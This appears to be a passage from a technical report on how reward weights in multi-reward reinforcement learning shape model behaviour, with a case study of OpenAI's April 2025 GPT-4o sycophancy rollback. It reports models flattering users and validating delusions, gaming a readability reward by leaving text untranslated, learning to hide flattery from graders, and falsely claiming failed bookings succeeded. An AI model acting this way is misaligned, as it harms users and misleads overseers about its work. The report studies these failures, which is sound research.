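A reward's effective weight, meaning how strongly it moves the model, depends on both the weight set in the configuration file and how much the reward varies among answers to the same prompt. If every answer in a group gets the same courtesy score, that score can't favor one answer over another, whatever its configured weight.

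*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this for large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage equals the reward's standard deviation (after weighting) divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In one of the paper's illustrations, two rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total's standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage almost entirely reflects the second reward, despite the equal weights.

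The same team trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. With Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model left the text in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. A GPT-4o-mini judge that was not used in training preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 35.6 percent of the time. When the team normalized each reward separately, much as GDPO does, that figure was 68.8 percent.

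So a new reward can dilute an old one even if the developer doesn't change the old one's weight. If a counterweight's score has a standard deviation of 1 and the developer adds an unrelated reward with a standard deviation of 3, the total's standard deviation becomes √10, and GRPO divides the counterweight's contribution by about 3.2 instead of 1. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single widely varying reward supplies 91 percent of the total's variance. All the rewards for a prompt share the same divisor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But the counterweight becomes weaker relative to the drift penalty, and weaker than it is on prompts where the new reward varies less.

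Leaving out the division isn't a safe remedy. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Across five runs, an average of 76 percent of its answers had the correct format after standard GRPO, and none did after GRPO without the division.

Giving a reward term more weight can lower the very score it is meant to raise. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned to write descriptions of business processes in a formal notation. Giving syntax 60 percent of the reward weight produced a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 for the best-performing reward design. According to the paper, the model's answers already had similar syntax before reinforcement learning, so once syntax dominated the total reward, the differences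 within a group of answers carried too little information to learn from.

Effective weight can vary within a single answer, too. GRPO and GDPO both give every token of an answer the same advantage. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, point out that credit from other rewards can then outweigh the penalty for an error. In their example, a database query is well formed and runs but selects the wrong column, and GDPO gives positive credit to the whole query, including that column. Their method finds the tokens that each reward depends on and concentrates the credit or penalty there. This modestly raised average accuracy, from 67.3 percent with GDPO to 68.6 percent for one model and from 71.6 to 73.2 percent for a larger one. The same problem could arise when an otherwise excellent reply opens with flattery. If the reply as a whole earns a positive advantage,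 training reinforces the flattery too.

### Halving a weight changed little

Liu and colleagues also tested directly what a change of weight does. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on competition mathematics. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Long-windedness can be thought of as the bad habit here and the length reward as the counterweight. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four weights for length. These are the shares of answers over the limit on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition:

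| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% |

Cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 made little difference to the share of long answers, and the step from 0.75 to 0.5 slightly reduced it. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, where it was still far below 85.6 percent.

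If the length reward caused the whole fall in over-limit answers from 85.6 to 2.1 percent under GRPO at weight 1.0, the log-odds formula predicts that halving its weight would leave 26 percent of answers over the limit, and quartering it 59 percent. The actual figures were 2.3 and 4.9 percent. The calculation is rough, because the correctness reward also affects length and training may have stopped short of the optimum. But a tenfold error suggests that developers can't infer a reward's influence from the weight they give it.

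Liu and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in difficulty, since writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. In their runs with a smaller model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness at first declined. GRPO can also cancel the length reward's weight completely when all the answers in a group are equally correct, because only the length reward varies and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages at any positive weight. This cancellation can't be the whole explanation, since GDPO was about as insensitive to the weight.

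When a habit is easy to avoid, an update might halve the weight of the reward term that discourages it without visible harm. But a new reward that is easy to earn through a bad habit can do much of its damage even at a small weight. User feedback added at a cautious weight of 0.1 may therefore have more than a tenth of the effect it would have at 1.0.

### Rewards that count only on a condition

A developer can also make one reward depend on another instead of adjusting their weights. Liu and colleagues replaced the length reward with a conditioned version that gives a point only if the answer is both short enough and correct, so a short wrong answer earns nothing.

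On AIME, with both weights at 1, the change raised accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent under GDPO and from 50.2 to 53.3 percent under GRPO. But it also raised the share of overlong answers, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent under GDPO and from 2.1 to 29.2 percent under GRPO. The weights also began to work roughly as intended. As the team lowered the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers across five mathematics tests rose under GRPO from 10.7 to 14.6, 17.1 and 20.2 percent. With the original length reward, it had stayed between 0.9 and 2.1 percent.

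The $1,000 deposit example shows why a condition can protect a fix. If the predicted thumbs-up counted only when the figure was right, the agreeing reply would get no reward from it, and the gap for agreement would go from −0.7 to −1.15. If a later update removed the separate reward for a correct figure but kept the condition, the gap would be −0.15, compared with +0.3 under the plain weighted sum.

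Han and colleagues suggested this kind of condition for their assistant's needless goodbyes. The reward for hearts would count only when the helpfulness score was high. They expected a helpfulness model to accept a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation and reject one in the middle, but left testing this to future work.

A condition on a reward works only as well as the check that decides whether it is met. A program can check whether a sum is right, but deciding whether a compliment is deserved requires a judge that may be biased and a cutoff that someone has to choose. The condition also restrains only the reward it applies to, so a later update could add another reward without one. Constrained training, covered in a later section, extends the idea by setting limits that the whole policy has to meet.

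### What happened when developers added a reward

Han and colleagues came closest to directly testing the worked example. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. At a weight of 0.1, users left hearts 9.7 percent more often than with the version that had no such reward, and the average helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. At 0.3, hearts rose by 28 percent and helpfulness fell by 16 percent. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

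The loss of helpfulness looks more like dilution than pull, because the team found that answers likely to earn hearts also tended to score well for helpfulness. Their explanation is that optimizing for hearts leaves less effort for the other goals. The helpfulness reward kept its weight and its own prompts, so any dilution must have come from the rewards sharing the model's parameters and the limited room to move away from the base policy. Alternatively, the correlation may have held for ordinary answers but broken down for answers trained to win hearts, such as those with needless goodbyes. The loss of safety fits pull better, since safe answers tended to earn fewer hearts. But if pull were the cause, safety should have fallen further when the weight on the hearts reward tripled, and no further drop occurred.

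The *GDPO* paper contains a second comparison of this kind. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs, first with two rewards and then with three. The first two were the share of tests passed and a conditioned length reward, which required a program to pass every test. The third was for code that runs without errors. The table gives the share of answers that exceeded the length limit on four collections of programming problems:

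| Problems | GRPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 5.2% | 11.2% | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| CodeContests | 14.2% | 19.3% | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| Codeforces | 18.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Taco | 11.8% | 14.7% | 10.8% | 10.6% |

When the third reward was added under GRPO, the share of overlong answers rose on three collections and fell slightly on Codeforces. Under GDPO, the share rose on two, fell on Codeforces and hardly changed on Taco. The new reward reduced the share of programs with errors throughout, for instance from 14.1 to 3.9 percent on CodeContests under GRPO.

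Liu and colleagues use these figures to compare the two algorithms. The comparison between two rewards and three is this report's, and it covers only one model. It gives some support to the idea that adding a reward can weaken the effect of an existing one that hasn't changed. Most of the improvement survived in every case, though, since between 74 and 83 percent of answers were too long before training.

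The figures can't separate dilution from pull either. Error-free programs may need more reasoning, in which case the new reward would favor long answers directly. Training with a third reward unrelated to length, such as a random score with the same spread, would help settle this. If overlong answers still became more common, dilution would be the better explanation.

### Rewards that are already nearly satisfied

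Several methods from 2026 change the weights automatically during training, usually by moving weight away from rewards that the model already satisfies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, explain that with fixed weights, a reward the model almost always earns can still drive large updates while harder goals go unmet. Suppose that 15 of 16 answers have the right format. Normalizing the format reward separately gives the one failure an advantage of −3.9, compared with −1 for each failure if half the answers had failed.

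Their method multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how close the batch's average reward is to its maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ controls how sharply the weight falls. In one experiment with a correctness reward and a length reward, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 22.8 percent under GDPO to 26.6 percent, and the average answer grew from 333 to 459 tokens. In a separate set of 15 comparisons, accuracy improved in 12, but the share of answers over the length limit was higher in 10. That share never exceeded 1.7 percent.

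That trade may be good for length or formatting, but it's riskier for a counterweight, because a counterweight scores near its maximum when the fix is working. If 95 percent of answers already avoid flattery, a pass-or-fail reward against flattery keeps only about a tenth of its set weight when γ is 0.75, the value the team chose for its main comparison with other methods. A reward that half the answers satisfy keeps about 60 percent. As flattery returned, s would fall and the counterweight would regain some weight, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. But training could settle at a higher rate of flattery than it would with fixed weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the model will keep meeting goals it has already met.

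*Focal Reward* (2026) applies a similar rule to the separate criteria of a rubric. Starting from two different sets of weights, it reached nearly the same distribution (the cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions). The method is therefore robust to poor initial weights, but training could also remove much of the extra weight that a developer deliberately gave a safety criterion. *DVAO* (2026) adapts the weights to how much each reward varies.

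*JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to evaluate other models' answers, adjusts reward weights with a rule that looks better suited to protecting a fix. Each reward has a target score. Its weight rises quickly when the score drops below the target and falls slowly when the score is above it, but always stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. If the minimum is high enough, a counterweight would keep some of its force even after the habit had almost disappeared.

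## OpenAI's account of its April 2025 sycophancy failure

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. This is the best-known case of a new reward upsetting an old balance, but it came without the published weights and scores available for most of the experiments described so far. OpenAI published two explanations, and in the second it came close to stating the counterweight view.

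### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation, but it doesn't mention a new reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the new version's personality but admitted that it still "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise.

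Users soon posted examples, several of which Georgetown Law collected. ChatGPT praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, the model said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted that the user was a messenger from God. These screenshots can't show how common the behavior was, but OpenAI agreed that the model had gone beyond flattery and had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

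On Sunday, April 27, Altman called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying" (CTV News, *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour*). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, called the change a temporary fix. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, according to a message from Altman (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). OpenAI published its first explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

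### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that while trying to improve the model's default personality, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In the second post, OpenAI explains that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have helped tip the model toward sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. The update also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such feedback can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the shift.

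This account includes both effects from the worked example on flattery. The weakening of the primary signal is dilution, and users' tendency to click in favor of agreement is pull. OpenAI puts dilution first and treats pull as something that made it worse.

Memory and fresher data aren't reward terms, and OpenAI doesn't explain how they could have diluted the primary reward. They might have done so by changing the prompts. If the primary reward was worse at detecting flattery in conversations that included saved facts about the user, training on more of those conversations would have weakened its effect against flattery, even if its assigned weight stayed the same. This is a guess, and OpenAI may have meant only that the update as a whole diluted the primary reward.

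OpenAI also did not say whether it lowered the primary signal's weight, though the signal could be diluted without that. Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", but this is an inference, since OpenAI disclosed no weights.

OpenAI's posts also leave it unclear whether its use of click data was new. The May 2 post describes the data as an additional reward introduced in the update, whereas the April 29 post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something OpenAI generally uses to teach its models. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time. Both posts could be right if OpenAI had previously used clicks another way, such as to choose training examples, and first made them a separate reward in this update. If the clicks were already part of the reward, the cause of the sycophancy would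 have to be a change in their weight or form.

### Why the tests passed

OpenAI checked the update in four ways, none of which was designed to catch sycophancy. The first was offline evaluation, which scores the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

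This kind of behavior could be measured, at least in retrospect. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, analyzed the ChatGPT transcript of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who fell into a delusional spiral after asking about pi. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reported that Adler judged more than 80 percent of the model's messages to Brooks should have been flagged for overvalidation, unwavering agreement or affirming Brooks's uniqueness, which he said were OpenAI's own metrics.

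The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users seeking help with something harmful. They would tend to miss sycophancy, because a person whose bad idea the model praises isn't malicious.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small share of users the new model and compared their reactions with other users'. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But the tests were a poor check on this change, because one of their measures was the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also the source of the new reward. A model trained to earn approving clicks should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better. The tests may also have been too short, if flattery pleases people at first and annoys them later.

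The fourth check, hands-on testing by staff who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, came closest to catching the problem. Some testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to look for. OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over these impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future releases.

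Monitoring already in place did catch a different regression in June 2025. According to OpenAI, the company withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after release, when automated tools detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of answers. OpenAI did not explain the increase, so the case is weak evidence about reward terms, but an update aimed at one behavior did coincide with a change in another.

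### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's account deserves some weight because the company knows what it changed and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing explanation. It also closely fits the counterweight view.

But OpenAI made this diagnosis within about a week and hedged it with "may have" and "we believe". It published no sycophancy rates for the versions before and after the update, and no result from retraining the model with one change removed. The rollback can't substitute for that experiment, because it reversed every change in the model at once and would have worked whichever one was responsible. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version it restored, so even the recovery had more than one possible cause.

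It is also uncertain whether an earlier fix existed, since OpenAI reported no measure of sycophancy before April 2025. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and Altman's remark about glazing suggests that the behavior was not new. The primary reward may have kept flattery at a moderate level without any deliberate correction. In that case, the episode shows that a balance can shift but is weaker evidence that a deliberate correction can be undone.

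Several other explanations remain possible. Each ChatGPT update includes fine-tuning on new example answers, which could have overwritten the model's restraint or taught it a gushing tone. The April 29 post mentions an attempt to make the model's personality more intuitive, which could have gone too far without any weakening of the primary reward. Memory could matter both during training and in use, because a model with a record of a user's beliefs has more to agree with. Willison had been suspicious of the memory feature. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

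The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", as Georgetown Law notes. The May 2 post doesn't list this among the causes. OpenAI restored the old model after changing the prompt, which suggests that the prompt wasn't the whole problem. The Sunday-night improvement is hard to interpret, because the new prompt might have helped by removing a bad instruction or by suppressing a tendency that training had produced.

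Two of the rival explanations look unlikely. OpenAI's written rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, so the company had not loosened its standard. The problem also can't be an artifact of a revised sycophancy test, because there was no such test.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Her account blames the click reward more than the May 2 post does. A Georgetown Law brief interprets the episode as reward hacking, in which a model exploits its scoring to win superficial approval, and also points to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff and testing time. Those cuts might explain why the company released the model, but not why the model flattered people. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted in the brief, thought that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how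 developers build and train models.

The case therefore moderately supports the weak version of the claim, that some corrections depend on a balance. The support would be much stronger if OpenAI had retrained the April model without the click reward and reported the results.

### A sycophancy score becomes a reward

OpenAI at first kept using feedback but changed how it did so. In its April 29 post, it said it was revising its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it went further and added a competing reward term based on a sycophancy score, which it computed on conversations resembling real use.

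gpt-5-main's score on the fixed test was about a third of the latest GPT-4o's, and early live traffic showed a slightly larger improvement. gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model, did better still, scoring 0.040 on the fixed test. The baseline is demanding because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o rather than the version it had withdrawn in April.

The new reward's contribution to this improvement is unknown. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI's section on sycophancy includes neither the reward's weight nor a comparison with a GPT-5 trained without it. The section also leaves out what happened to the click reward. If OpenAI kept that reward, the fix depends on the new one continuing to outweigh it.

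*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that making sycophancy subtler is a large improvement in the short term, but argues that penalizing a particular behavior teaches a model to hide it. The penalty applies only to flattery that the grader detects. If users also reward flattery that the grader misses, training could replace the obvious kind with the undetected kind while the measured score stays low. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out unless its live measurements used a grader that detects what the training grader missed.

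### Warmer models and an incomplete record

OpenAI soon faced pressure in the other direction, as users complained that GPT-5 was too formal. In August 2025, it made the model "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI said its internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous GPT-5 personality. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how praising people's questions differs from sycophancy. The objection matters for measurement because a grader that accepts "Good question" will find no increase in sycophancy when the phrase becomes common.

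In November OpenAI replaced GPT-5 Instant with a model that its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes as "now warmer". A spokesperson told Axios that people often conflate warmth with sycophancy, and that OpenAI can train and test the two separately.

Research from Oxford suggests that this independence is not automatic. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) tested five models and found that training them to sound warmer made them up to 30 percent less accurate and about 40 percent more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. The effect was strongest when users expressed sadness. Follow-up experiments suggested that the warmth training caused the effect, rather than fine-tuning in general.

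The Oxford result and the spokesperson's statement are compatible, because a developer could train for warmth and use a separate reward to suppress sycophancy. But warmth and sycophancy would then be independent only while that reward was strong enough, as the counterweight view predicts.

A continuing series of sycophancy scores would show whether OpenAI has managed this, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has no such score. It describes the safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's, which may or may not include the sycophancy reward. It also reports on emotional reliance, meaning responses that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had begun testing for this in October 2025 as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also report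 results on emotional reliance, but their sections on safety and mental health contain no sycophancy score.

| Release | Compared with | Result OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main, August 2025 | Latest GPT-4o | Sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 |
| Warmer GPT-5, August 2025 | Previous GPT-5 personality | No rise in sycophancy |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | October version of GPT-5 Instant | Slightly worse on emotional reliance |
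| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | No significant change on emotional reliance |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better on emotional reliance |

Of the results in the table, GPT-5.1's comes closest to showing a fix weakening as a model became warmer. The model did worse on the fixed test, and early live measurements also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. It still did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant. Warmth may not have been the cause, because the update changed other things too. The slower GPT-5.1 Thinking also did slightly worse on the fixed test, but it did better in live use, with high statistical confidence.

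Emotional reliance is an imperfect proxy for sycophancy, because a model can encourage someone to see friends more often and still agree with their wrong sums. The last three comparisons don't show a continuous trend, since each uses a different starting model and OpenAI revised the test between cards. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

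Meanwhile, OpenAI kept adjusting its models' tone. In January 2026 it changed the system prompt to make ChatGPT's default personality more conversational, and it then made the personality more measured. In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which used fewer caveats. OpenAI said this release directly reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and flow, but did not say whether it used that feedback as a reward. It also cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in March, and made everyday conversation more natural in May. OpenAI did not mention sycophancy in the release notes for these changes, and the notes through May 2026 list no second withdrawal of a model for flattery.

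An outside leaderboard, however, Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* (2026), lists a higher sycophancy rate for GPT-5.2 (53 percent) than for GPT-4o (34 percent). This is weak evidence that the fix failed, because the test has only 100 items and may measure something different from OpenAI's grader. But it is a reason not to assume that GPT-5's improvement carried over to every later model.

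So the fix probably held through the first warmth update, if OpenAI's internal tests were sound. Whether it has held since is unknown. No failure as conspicuous as April's has followed, which suggests there was no complete relapse, but a gradual one could escape notice, as the April update's sycophancy did in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI could largely settle the question by running its August 2025 test on its current models and publishing the scores beside those of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

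## Why user approval rewards agreement, and what offsets it

OpenAI's explanation of its April 2025 failure assumes that a reward built from users' clicks can favor agreeable answers. The +1.2 gap for the user-feedback reward in the worked example on flattery rests on the same assumption. If approval didn't favor agreement, premise 2 would fail for sycophancy, and developers would have no reward for agreement to outweigh. Shapira and colleagues trace how a preference for agreement could pass from people's ratings into a reward and then into a model's behavior.

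### From ratings to a reward gap

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose between two answers. It assumes that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

where r is the score the reward model gives. It follows that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference. If people choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60 percent of the time, the reward model fits their choices by scoring the agreeing answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

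Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user believes something false. They take every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the average difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers, so any bias the raters have carries over to the reward.

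An average of log-odds can have a different sign from a count of wins. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time and the tenth loses 99 percent of the time, agreement wins 54 percent of the comparisons but has a reward gap of −0.09. The rule can also fail when people's choices are too inconsistent for any set of scores to fit. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which agreement has an advantage of 0.32 in the ratings but a disadvantage of 0.07 in the learned reward. They prove that a bias still produces a positive gap if it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs.

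Raters might favor agreement because they share the user's mistaken belief, or because agreement feels supportive even when they don't share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. ChatGPT users do this when they give an answer a thumbs-up.

### From a reward gap to more agreement

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for any other answer. In the optimal policy, π₀(y) exp(βR(y)) / Z, the divisor Z equals the base policy's average of exp(βR). The new agreement rate is therefore the base policy's average of A × exp(βR), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives

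change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(βR)) / Z

Z is always positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when the covariance is positive. This is the same as the earlier condition that exp(βR) is higher on average among agreeing answers.

When optimization is weak, exp(βR) and Z are both close to 1, with exp(βR) approximately 1 + βR. The change is then roughly βp(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the base rate. For the worked example at equal halves, this gives 2 × 0.21 × 0.10, or 4.2 points. The exact change is 4.4 points, from 30 to 34.4 percent.

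The average gap can be misleading under stronger optimization, as it was in the earlier case where a few flattering answers received much higher rewards than the rest.

### How often rewards favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's earlier answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to correct it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

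So these rewards favored correction on most prompts. Some of the measured preference for agreement may also reflect a preference for its style, since the instructions for agreeing answers prohibited any hint that the user could be wrong. The team did not control for length or tone.

They then used best-of-N selection to test whether the gap predicts behavior. This method draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimization without any training. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with users more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. Because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, the result mainly shows that a gap found in one model's answers carries over to another's.

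The team also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, though they did this for only one model. The later version was more sycophantic, which is a little surprising if the reward in that training resembled the ones they tested, unless the prompts that favored agreement had larger gaps or base rates closer to one half.

People's actual choices show a weaker preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human choices between answers. A language model rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from 0 to 6. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

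| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people also prefer agreement when the user is right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could learn from those cases that agreement is good in general. The largest figure in the table, which is for claims that deserved correction, comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. This fits the conjecture about such raters. HH-RLHF fits it less well, because its crowdworkers barely favored agreement with those claims, even though they judged answers as if the requests were their own.

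These figures suggest that the worked example exaggerated the pull toward flattery. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer in 59 percent of pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In the Bradley-Terry model, that implies a reward gap of about 0.36, while the example's gap of 1.2 would require 77 percent. With a gap of 0.36, a weight of 1 on the older rewards and 1/2 on user feedback, the flattery rate would rise from 5.5 to 7.7 percent instead of 16. If both weights were 1/2, it would reach 18 percent, but halving the weight on the older rewards would by itself raise it to 14. The estimate is rough because the data record choices between answers rather than clicks, and many of the claims were true. Still, it suggests that when a developer adds user feedback, the weight taken from older rewards may matter more than the users' bias.

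### The smallest sufficient penalty

A developer could offset the bias by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward R of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large λ has to be. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the one that training on R alone would produce, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. With the right λ, ordinary training on the reward R − λA produces exactly that policy, where A is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise.

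The value of λ follows from the odds of agreement. Let m₁ be the base policy's average of exp(βR) among agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among the rest. Training with the penalty multiplies the odds by exp(−βλ) × m₁/m₀. The odds stay where they started if this product is 1, so

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

If the result is negative, λ is zero, because training already makes agreement rarer.

When all agreeing answers earn one reward and all others earn another, m₁/m₀ is exp(β × gap), and the penalty simply equals the combined gap. In the worked example at equal halves, the gap is +0.1, so a penalty of 0.1 restores the base rate of 30 percent. It does not restore the fix. For a rate of 5.5 percent, the combined gap has to be −1.0 again, which takes a penalty of 1.1. Other weights require other penalties:

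| Old weight | New weight | Combined gap | Penalty for 30% or less | Penalty for 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1/2 | 1 | +0.70 | 0.70 | 1.70 |

Suppose the developer sets the penalty to 1.1 when user feedback and the other reward term each have a weight of one half, and a later update doubles the weight on user feedback. The combined gap, including the penalty, goes from −1.0 to −0.4, and flattery rises from 5.5 to 16 percent, even though the penalty stays the same.

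When answers of the same kind earn different rewards, the penalty needed also depends on β, which sets how strongly training optimizes for reward. If one in ten flattering answers earns +3 and the rest earn −1, keeping flattery at its base rate requires no penalty at a β of 0.5 but a penalty of 1.85 at a β of 2. A developer who trained harder without changing the rewards could therefore undo the fix.

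Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. A separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, so they derive a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. That value holds only the average rate of agreement steady, so agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

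The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell when the user's belief is false. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user. Training could increase any agreement the detector misses, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* warned of this risk for GPT-5.

### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training used new conversations and made well-rated behavior more likely and badly rated behavior less likely. In therapy-like chats, users approved when the model supported plans to take drugs or steal. In a booking task, they disliked hearing that a booking had failed. Although the model had already received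 safety training, within a few rounds it was encouraging the plans and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

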